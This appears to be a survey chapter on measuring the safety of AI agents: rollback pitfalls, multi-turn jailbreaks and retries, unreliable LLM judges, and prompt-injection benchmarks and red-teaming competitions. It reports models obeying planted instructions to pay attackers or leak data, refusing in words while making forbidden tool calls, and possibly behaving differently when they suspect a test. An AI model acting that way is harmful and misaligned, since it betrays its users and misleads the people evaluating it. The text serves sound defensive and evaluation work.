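A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's surroundings, such as its files and running programs. Most turns don't change anything worth saving, so the harness can skip the checkpoint after those turns. Shah and Kathrotia describe work in which restoring checkpoints recovered the local state where rewinding the conversation alone had failed. The harness should restore the conversation, the memory and the files to the same moment, or the agent may continue with a memory of edits that no longer exist.

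An agent that goes back to a checkpoint and tries again often repeats the same error. AgentRewind, another system in the survey, therefore resumes with information from the earlier attempts. This requires care after a prompt injection, because a note about what went wrong could carry the planted instruction into the new attempt.

Restoring a checkpoint can't recall an email the agent has already sent. Staging can help with actions like this. The harness holds outside actions in a buffer and releases them after a further check. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works similarly. If the harness held the Acme payment until the evening, the user would have a few hours to ring the supplier and cancel the payment. But an agent often needs the result of an action before it can continue. For example, it can't get a colleague's answer while its question is still in the buffer. Staging therefore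 suits payments and deletions better than conversations. Some web agents instead use a model to predict what a click will do before they make it.

Undoing a run can cause a new mistake. Suppose the user approves one payment, the agent makes it, and the program then crashes. The harness restores a checkpoint from just before the payment, where the approval still looks unused, and the agent pays again. Single-use approval codes don't prevent this if the harness issues a fresh code on each retry. The harness has to count how often the agent has used each approval and store that count where a rollback won't reset it.

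## What single-prompt safety tests miss

Developers decide how many controls an agent needs partly by testing the model inside it. In the standard safety test, the model replies once to each harmful request on a fixed list, and a judge labels each reply as harmful or not. The test reports the share of harmful replies. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they don't measure what happens when users build up a request over many messages, try again after a refusal, or get the agent to act as well as write.

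### The standard test

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is the historical template for these tests. Earlier researchers had used at least nine different set-ups, so nobody could compare their results. One overlooked setting, the length of the model's reply, could change the measured attack success rate by up to 30%.

Mazeika and colleagues fixed the reply length at 512 tokens and wrote 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images. For each behaviour $y$, an attack method writes $N$ test prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$. The model $f$ replies once to each prompt, and a classifier $c$ returns 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The attack success rate is

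$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y).$$

This procedure allowed 18 attack methods to be compared on 33 models and defences under the same conditions. Each model always chose its most likely next token, so a given prompt always produced the same reply and the results were reproducible. But most products add some randomness, so a user who repeats a refused request may get a different answer.

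A test's results also depend on whether its requests are really harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another evaluation. One was a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence, which a model can answer without breaking any provider's rules. They considered only one of the ten prompts about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Models had answered 31% to 52% of the 160 prompts without any attack, which probably reflects problems with the prompts more than weaknesses in the models.

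### Earlier turns

Safety often declines over a conversation. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical conversations in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third.

Safety scores fall more for some models than for others between single prompts and conversations, so a single-prompt test can misrank models. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) found a correlation of 0.73 between models' scores in the two settings. GLM-4-32B rose from sixth place on single prompts to first in conversations, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

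In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared one-turn and multi-turn versions of the same harmful requests. Their benchmark contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns. In a separate test, they used their attack generator to spread each of 50 new single-turn requests over a conversation. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on the first try.

| Model | One turn | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
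|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Conversations succeeded more often than one-turn prompts on all three models, but the gains were modest and the longest conversations weren't always the most effective. With only 50 one-turn prompts, a rate of 8% is four successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 19%.

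Song and colleagues also report that attack success rose by up to 44.8 percentage points from one turn to six in the main benchmark. This figure is less reliable because it comes from the five categories with the lowest one-turn success rates, some of which may have been low by chance. The researchers had also chosen the benchmark's conversations because they succeeded against several models, while a different generator wrote the one-turn prompts. However, the scripts are fixed, so a person who adapts each message to the model's replies might succeed more often.

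### Repeated tries

If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

For $p = 1\%$ and $K = 100$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. At 3% per try, it is about 95%. A model that refuses 99% of attacks may therefore offer little protection against someone who can try 100 times.

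In practice, repeated tries are not independent, partly because some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. Suppose one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate per try is 1%, and trying each request 100 times still succeeds for only 1% of requests. Results from Song and colleagues on the older CoSafe dataset show a milder version of this. Attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 6.3% of the time on the first try and 23.8% of the time within ten tries. If the tries had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate within ten tries would have been 48%.

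Tests that allow only one try can also miss the effect of making a model's replies more random. Chouldechova and colleagues raised the randomness of replies from two versions of Llama 2, an old model. The success rate for one try stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the rate for 49 tries rose because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

Attackers can learn from each refusal, which makes later tries more likely to succeed. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, point out that the relationship between the number of tries and the success rate differs for near-duplicate prompts, random variations and adaptive attacks. They recommend choosing the number of tries before the test and reporting the success rate at several points up to that number, because testers can't reliably calculate the rate for 100 tries from the rate for one.

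### One-try scores and reliability

Models are also less reliable on ordinary questions than their one-try scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, the same five averaged 86%.

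If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being correct, all 16 would be correct only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because errors were concentrated in certain questions. Across models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. With only one reply per question, a tester can't tell these two kinds of question apart.

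Requiring consistency also widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be correct.

The exam measures ability, not safety, and its designers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the 86% can't be read as a refusal rate. But an attacker needs a safeguard to fail only once, so a high score on one try is weak evidence for safety as well.

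### The choice of judge

Most tests use a language model as the judge, and its errors affect the result. Let $\alpha$ be the true attack success rate, $s$ the share of harmful replies that the judge correctly labels harmful, and $h$ the share of harmless replies that it wrongly labels harmful. The expected measured rate is

$$s\alpha + h(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates can still be 46% and 60%. This happens, for instance, if the judge counts a share $s = 0.76$ of successful attacks and $h = 0.16$ of failed attacks as successful for the first model, and $s = 0.90$ and $h = 0.30$ for the second. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies.

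Differences between real judges can be much larger. On the MultiBreak conversations, the attack success rate against DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was 83% with Llama Guard as the judge and 27% with GPT-4o-mini. When Song and colleagues compared judges with human raters on DeepSeek's replies, Llama Guard agreed with the humans 77% of the time and a GPT judge only 13%. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's replies, the GPT judge agreed with them 89% of the time and Llama Guard 78%. A developer therefore can't validate a judge on one model and assume it will work on another.

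*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked LLM judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that they did only slightly better than chance on average and overstated the success of attacks. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at recognising violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

Building a benchmark from prompts that judges mark as successful attacks could affect which weaknesses it appears to reveal. While Song and colleagues were building MultiBreak this way, the share of prompts about high-risk regulated advice grew from 8% to 25%. They attribute such shifts to some categories being easier to attack than others. The share would also grow if a judge too readily labelled ordinary advice as harmful.

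### How budget and judge change the ranking

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much results depend on the judge and on the attacker's budget, meaning how many messages and retries the attacker gets. They ran five multi-turn attack methods on 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. Each method first used its original settings, with up to 50 interactions, and its own judge. The researchers then limited every method to ten interactions, required three judges to agree on each success, or did both. These are the results on GPT-4o:

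| Attack method | Original budget and judge | Limited budget | Three judges agree | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| B | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| C | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| D | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| E | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Method D rose from fourth place to first, although its success rate fell slightly. Most of method C's original score came from a lenient judge, while method E depended heavily on a large budget. Requiring three judges to agree applies the same standard to every method, but it doesn't give the true success rate, because one overly cautious judge can veto a real success.

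*Style Over Substance* (2026) found that models' safety rankings on a standard set of jailbreak responses changed with the choice of judge, and even with random sampling alone. Small differences on a safety leaderboard are therefore a poor reason to choose one model over another.

### Saying and doing

A model can refuse a request in words and still carry it out with a tool. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found that when the system message encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden tool call in 211 of the 266 interactions (79%) where its text refused a harmful request. A judge that read only the text would have counted all 211 as safe.

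Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also refuse them when they have tools. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and a version with tools. They used code to check the tool calls for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data. Models made unsafe tool calls for between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests they refused in chat.

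Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low rate isn't evidence of good judgement about tools. Adding safety reminders to the system message cut Qwen's rate of unsafe calls from 63% to 39% and Gemma 3 27B's from 25% to 3%, so part of the problem comes from the instructions the models are given.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because only the versions with tools mentioned specific tools. The five models were also fairly small and open-weight. Still, the results are a good reason to score an agent by its actions.

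Tests that score actions also need to check whether the policy allowed them. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 attacks from a competition in which people tried to make a payment agent send money to recipients its policy didn't permit. At one policy level, 79% of the runs contained a payment request. Counting every request as a failure would have given a 79% failure rate, but the policy allowed payments to one approved recipient, and only 25 of 34,972 runs sent money to anyone else.

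### Whether conversations add more than extra tries

Multi-turn attacks may succeed more often partly because they send more messages. A fair comparison would give a one-turn attacker one try for each turn in the conversation. In the test by Song and colleagues, one-turn attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 8% of the time, and conversations of two to six turns succeeded 20.8% of the time. At the 8% rate, six independent one-turn tries would succeed at least once 39% of the time. Real tries aren't fully independent, so 39% is probably too high, but the test can't rule out that simple repetition would work just as well as a conversation.

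Chouldechova and colleagues found that repeating a prompt can be an effective attack. They sent unaltered prompts to Llama 2 up to 50 times with highly random replies, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best elaborate attack reached 88% on the same model, and most others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges and many of the prompts were barely harmful, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But researchers who propose a complicated attack should first show that it works better than resending the original prompt.

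The payment attack results also call for caution. Uchibeke sent 14 models either the attacker's last message alone or the full sequence of messages. At the three policy levels that allowed only certain recipients, forbidden payments rose from 10 with the last message alone to 130 with the full sequence. However, 112 of the 130 came from one category, in which nearly all the successful attacks included a fake record of the recipient passing a check. Outside that category, the number rose only from 9 to 18. The last messages were also at a disadvantage when sent alone because they were written to follow the earlier ones.

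Repetition can't explain every case. In the example of the company's unpublished revenue, a user could ask any one of the three questions a hundred times without learning the total. A test with one question per conversation would therefore miss the leak, however many tries it allowed.

### Tests without outside safeguards

Testing a model on its own can overstate the risk of a product that has other protections. In the payment study, the models sent money to forbidden recipients in 140 of 76,842 runs at the three restricted levels. When code checked each payment against the policy, no money went to forbidden recipients in 69,297 runs, and 25,370 permitted payments still went through. Uchibeke's company makes this check. The absence of forbidden payments is close to guaranteed by design, as it would be with any fixed list of recipients.

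Protections that rely on a model's judgement reduce the risk less completely. When Song and colleagues tested a defence against multi-turn jailbreaks on GPT-4.1-mini, the attacks' success rate fell from 71.0% to 19.4%. A developer who knew only the first figure would overestimate the danger to users of the protected system, but about one attack in five still succeeded.

### What a conversation test should report

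Ulurmak and Kurban list details that a safety test needs to specify before anyone can interpret its success rate. For conversations, their list and the judge problems described by Chouldechova and colleagues suggest reporting the following:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Turns | The maximum number, whether the attacker adapts to replies, and whether each trial starts with an empty history |
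| Tries | A limit chosen in advance, the success rate after one try and after several, and how the tries differ |
| Judge | Whether success means one harmful reply or a completed harmful task, and the judge's error rates on each model |
| Safeguards | The model version, system message and tools, and which filters and permission rules were on |
| Harmless refusals | The share of harmless conversations of similar length that the system refuses or cuts short |

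Refusals of harmless questions can be concentrated in a few topics, which an average refusal rate doesn't show. In the exam by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time on elementary questions, but the refusals occurred in only 4.4% of the question groups. Most users would probably see none, while someone working on an affected topic might see them repeatedly.

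## How attack benchmarks for agents work and what their scores mean

Because an agent can refuse a request in words and still carry it out, benchmarks for agents give the model tools and check what it does with them. The best known for prompt injection is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which is built around everyday office tasks. Progent, FIDES, NOMOS and ToolFence all report results on it, and in May 2026 *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* used it as the main test for 13 models. Its code is public and researchers can compare a new defence with two years of earlier results, which is probably a large part of why it is still used despite being old for this field.

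### What AgentDojo consists of

AgentDojo simulates four workplaces, each with its own tools and made-up data. A user task is a legitimate request, such as paying a bill stored in a file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The emails, files and web pages contain placeholders where an outsider could plausibly have written text, and the benchmark fills them with the attacker's instructions. It pairs every user task with every injection task in the same workplace.

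| Workplace | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Later versions are larger. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairings.

After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated data to determine whether the bill was paid and whether money reached the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

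### Three separate scores

Benign utility is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. The other two scores come from the attacked cases. For case $c$, let $s(c)$ be 1 if the agent completes the user's task and $a(c)$ be 1 if it carries out the attacker's goal. Over $n$ cases,

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c a(c), \qquad \text{utility under attack} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c s(c)\,(1 - a(c)).$$

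Utility under attack therefore counts only the runs in which the agent did the user's work and nothing for the attacker.

A low attack success rate can simply mean that the agent is incompetent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often bungled the attacker's task even after accepting it. A defence can also lower the rate by stopping the agent from working at all. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent's model:

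| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| CaMeL (published figures) | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |

The detector stopped most attacks but also halved the work the agent completed. CaMeL, like FIDES, keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the actions. The Sanitizer is a second language model that reads each tool result and deletes anything that looks like a planted instruction.

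In the row without a defence, utility under attack and attack success add up to about 108%. The sum can exceed 100% because Bhagwatkar and colleagues counted a user's task as solved whether or not the attack also succeeded. The agent must therefore have completed both the user's task and the attacker's in at least about 8% of cases.

### What a score of zero shows

The Sanitizer's score of zero is stronger evidence that AgentDojo is a weak test than that the Sanitizer is a strong defence. The Sanitizer is a language model that reads text an attacker wrote, and it needs no training or task-specific rules. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that such a simple defence can saturate the existing benchmarks because the benchmarks have weak attacks, software bugs and badly chosen measures.

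On Agent Security Bench, the Sanitizer let through 16.3% of attacks, partly because the benchmark counts any call to an attacker's tool as a successful attack, even if the tool does something harmless. InjecAgent uses tool results fixed in advance, so it can't measure utility.

An attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo shows that a defence stops one family of attack texts on a particular set of office tasks. The result is still useful because a defence that fails here is unlikely to work in a harder test. Whether a successful defence would also stop other attacks depends on how it works. A fixed rule on payments would also stop reworded attacks, but a model that has to recognise an attack may not.

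### Why fixed attack lists flatter defences

A developer who tests against a public list of attacks can see them while building the defence, and may produce a filter that recognises phrases common in that list. Debenedetti and colleagues anticipated this problem and wrote that AgentDojo was not meant to be a static benchmark. They designed it so that researchers could add attacks aimed at each new defence, but many have kept using the attacks that came with it.

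*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on ten defences and five models. For the adaptive attacks, a simulated attacker revised its injections knowing only whether earlier ones had succeeded. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that agent, but only Progent, which restricts tool calls, did the same against adaptive attacks.

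*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) reports that adaptive attacks defeated twelve published defences, most of them at success rates above 90%, although the original evaluations of most had found rates near zero. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports a smaller gap for small models trained to resist injections.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same problem in a model that had looked robust. For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks against an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, developing them on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and measuring them on others. The success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one, and the new attacks also worked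 in the other three workplaces. The model is long out of date, but the experiment shows that a model can score well against old attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

CAISI also recommends reporting the success rate for each attack goal separately. Attacks in its tests succeeded 57% of the time on average across five goals (80% when it allowed 25 tries), but one goal was to send a harmless email and another was to run a malicious program. An agent that mostly sends harmless emails could have the same average as one that mostly runs malicious programs.

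Attack success also depends on how much the user's request leaves open. Ma and colleagues compared three types of task. "Pay $100 to this account" specifies both the action and its details, while "pay the bill in this file" leaves the details to the file. "Do what Alice's email asks" leaves the action itself to outside text, and attacks succeeded much more often on tasks of this type. Precise requests therefore make an agent look safer than it is, as they did in the tests for overeager actions.

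### When the user asks for harm

AgentDojo assumes an honest user, while *AgentHarm* (2024) tests what an agent does when the user asks for something harmful that takes several tool calls. It scores both whether the agent agrees and whether it can finish the task, since an agent that agrees and then fails does less damage. The tools are simple stand-ins with no real-world effects. The designers withheld 30% of the tasks and never sent them to public model services, which makes it harder for developers to train on them, even by accident.

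A good result on one of these benchmarks is almost no evidence of a good result on the other, because an agent that always obeys its user would do well on AgentDojo and badly on AgentHarm.

### LivePI and the effect of a real harness

Simulated mailboxes leave out details that matter in practice, such as how a harness handles a message from a group chat. To capture these details, *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) ran the agent OpenClaw on a real server with test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. The researchers tried 169 attacks on each of five models. A language model judged the results, and the researchers also checked concrete effects such as sent emails and transactions. The overall attack success rate ranged from 10.7% to 29.6% across the models. The table gives results for three of them.

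| Where the attack was planted | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% | 12% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 34% | 30% |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Public web notes | 50 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 27.2% | 29.6% |

The group-chat attacks succeeded every time on all five models, which suggests a cause outside the models. Zhao and colleagues examined OpenClaw's code and found that it passed messages from anyone in the group to the model as user messages, so a stranger's instruction had the same authority as the user's. A benchmark that used its own harness instead of OpenClaw's would not have revealed this fault.

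The fault also accounts for most of the successful attacks in some totals. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chats. Without those cases, its rate would be 3 in 154, or about 2%, while GPT-5.3-Codex would still be at 20%. The totals also depend on how many cases each channel has. Averaging the five rows equally would put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 30%, because the two channels with its highest rates have the fewest cases.

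Zhao and colleagues then added a text filter and a policy check on tool calls, and no attack on GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded. They had written seven of the rules for the resources these attacks target, and they tested the defence on only one model. They don't present this result as evidence of general protection.

### Correct work with an unauthorised action on the side

In a large shared workspace, an agent may never open the file that contains the attack. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how often agents read the planted text as well as how often they acted on it. Its tasks come from banking, consulting and law, and each workspace contains 115 to 328 files. It tested twelve models on 180 cases each, and overall attack success ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 58% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

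An agent's performance on its assigned tasks was poor evidence that it would behave safely. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best average score on the professional tasks, 0.877 out of 1, but carried out the attacker's goal in 33% of cases. A client who received a correct valuation would have no reason to suspect that the agent had also shared confidential details with someone else.

An attack success rate of zero is easier to interpret when the benchmark records whether the agent read the planted instructions. In 30 cases where a program planted instructions while the agent was working, neither GPT-6 Astra nor Gemini 3.8 Flash obeyed any. But GPT-6 Astra read the planted text in only 17% of cases (about 5), while Gemini read it in 90% (about 27). If the cases were independent, GPT-6 Astra's result would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45% when it reads the text, compared with about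 11% for Gemini.

Results also depended heavily on how the attack reached the agent. GPT-6 Astra resisted every attack that relied on planted text, but when users asked it to run a script that an attacker had secretly supplied or replaced, it caused the attacker's intended harm in 80% to 100% of cases. Most other models also did badly on these script attacks, though Claude Opus 5 caused the harm in only 3% to 27% of cases. Checks that compare the agent's actions with the user's request have trouble catching these attacks because the user did ask for the script to run.

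Agents were also more careful with outsiders than with colleagues. They often refused to email secrets to an outside address but put the same information in a shared folder or calendar that an unauthorised coworker could read. Yang and colleagues ran each case only once, and the 180 cases all come from 15 underlying tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

### Public red-teaming competitions

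Competitions offer prize money for finding new attacks instead of using a fixed list. The security company Gray Swan has run the largest, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers one from spring 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a later one that CAISI helped to analyse.

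| | Spring 2025 | Later competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Models that resisted every attack | 0 | 0 |

The 2025 competition included jailbreaks as well as injections. Attacks planted in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. In the later competition, an attack usually also had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer, so that the user would suspect nothing. Success rates there ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

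These rates depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the later competition could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. About 3% of all attempts succeeded, but nearly 13% of the 67,634 submissions did. The rates also depend on who chose to attack which model, and Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled people influenced them disproportionately.

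Participants had some advantages over real attackers, because they could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. But each attack had only one turn to work, and the contest ended after a few weeks. Successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that people were running out of ideas, so more time would probably have produced more successful attacks.

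CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends red-teaming competitions particularly for models that already resist known attacks. It also reports that attacks developed against robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A test that reuses attacks developed against an older, weaker model may therefore make a newer model look more secure than it is.

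Competition attacks become outdated once they are made into a fixed benchmark, as any fixed list of attacks does. The organisers of the 2025 competition turned 4,700 of its attacks into a benchmark and planned a private leaderboard so that developers couldn't tune their models to it. Gray Swan also repeats the contests with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, followed by one against production agent harnesses. The last of these opened in October with $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

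Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in 2024 clever contestants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. He said that developers have since made their models substantially more robust, and that fewer people now have the skills to attack them. A falling success rate could therefore partly reflect a shortage of good attackers.

### The Trajectory Labs test

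In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and Codex on 72 prompt injection scenarios, running each scenario ten times. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results, but had no access to the scenarios beforehand. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, for instance by leaking sensitive data or committing fraud.

| Agent | Without action review | With action review |
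|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The review was auto mode for Claude and Auto-review for Codex. The zero means that none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three models. To find out how high the true success rate could still be, suppose that each of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound,

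$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For $n = 720$, the bound is about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are not ten separate pieces of evidence if the agent tends to respond to the same attack in the same way. In the extreme case, where every repeat gives the same result, the test contains only 72 observations and the bound rises to about 4%. If $\rho$ is the correlation between repeats of a scenario, the effective number of observations is roughly

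$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{720}{1 + 9\rho}.$$

A correlation of 0.5 would leave about 131 observations and a bound of 2.3%. The 4% figure is safer for predicting how the agent would handle a new scenario, but it still assumes that the new scenario resembles the 72 in the test.

The same problem affects the result for Codex, where 42 of 720 runs (5.83%) were successful attacks. Those successes could come from 42 scenarios that each worked once or from as few as five that worked nearly every time, and Anthropic doesn't report which. In the most concentrated case, chance could barely explain a gap of five scenarios to none, and it is a less likely explanation because three Claude models had no successful attacks against them.

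The test also provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. Their average attack success rate of 0.09% matches two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Auto-review had more attacks to stop, and successful attacks on Codex fell from 137 to 42.

Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't among those tested, so the zero doesn't show how the newer Claude models would fare against attacks tuned on them. Attackers have succeeded against Opus 5 elsewhere, in Gray Swan's test and, according to Johann Rehberger, in auto mode itself. Neither result contradicts the zero, because an attacker needs only one attack that works and can try scenarios outside the 72 tested.

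Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. Codex may do better with OpenAI's extension, particularly since attack success differed between browser tasks and text-only ones. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

### Clean starts

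AgentDojo starts each case with the same fresh data, which makes results repeatable but rules out attacks that unfold over time. An agent that saves a false account number on Monday and sends money to it on Tuesday would pass a test that ends on Monday. AgentDojo-MQ partly fixes this by spreading tasks over several requests, and LivePI's server keeps files and conversation history as a real one would. However, Shah and Kathrotia point out that no single benchmark yet follows a fault from an injection through a lossy summary and a distorted memory to an incomplete rollback. Researchers have mostly measured these failures one at a time, so nobody knows how often one leads to the next.

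### Models that recognise a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. AgentDojo's invented people and standard attack wording have been public since 2024, so they could be in a model's training data. Even in a new benchmark, an almost empty mailbox or an implausible company can reveal that the scenario is a test.

A model that suspects it is being tested might take more care than it would in real use, which would make the agent look safer than it is. It might also go ahead with a fake bank transfer because it decides the transfer can't hurt anyone, which would make the agent look less safe than it is. Withholding tasks, as AgentHarm does, stops a model from memorising the answers but not from recognising a test. Using live accounts, as LivePI does, removes some of the clues. Testers could measure the effect of this suspicion by running the same attack in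 an obviously artificial setting and a realistic one, then comparing the agent's actions.

### Costs that go unreported

The Trajectory Labs results include no figure for completed work. Anthropic has published a low false positive rate for auto mode, but it was measured on other tasks with an earlier version. Competitions have the same gap, since they reward successful attacks rather than useful work.

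The unreported loss of utility can be large, as it was for FIDES on AgentDojo. Most of the defences tested in *AutoDojo* either lost considerable utility or were insecure.

A reported interruption rate applies only to the tasks used to measure it. LivePI's defence interrupted 9 of 899 tool calls on a separate set of ordinary tasks, but its custom rules didn't cover many of the tools in those tasks. Zhao and colleagues expect more interruptions where an agent handles more sensitive resources, which is where a company would most want the defence.
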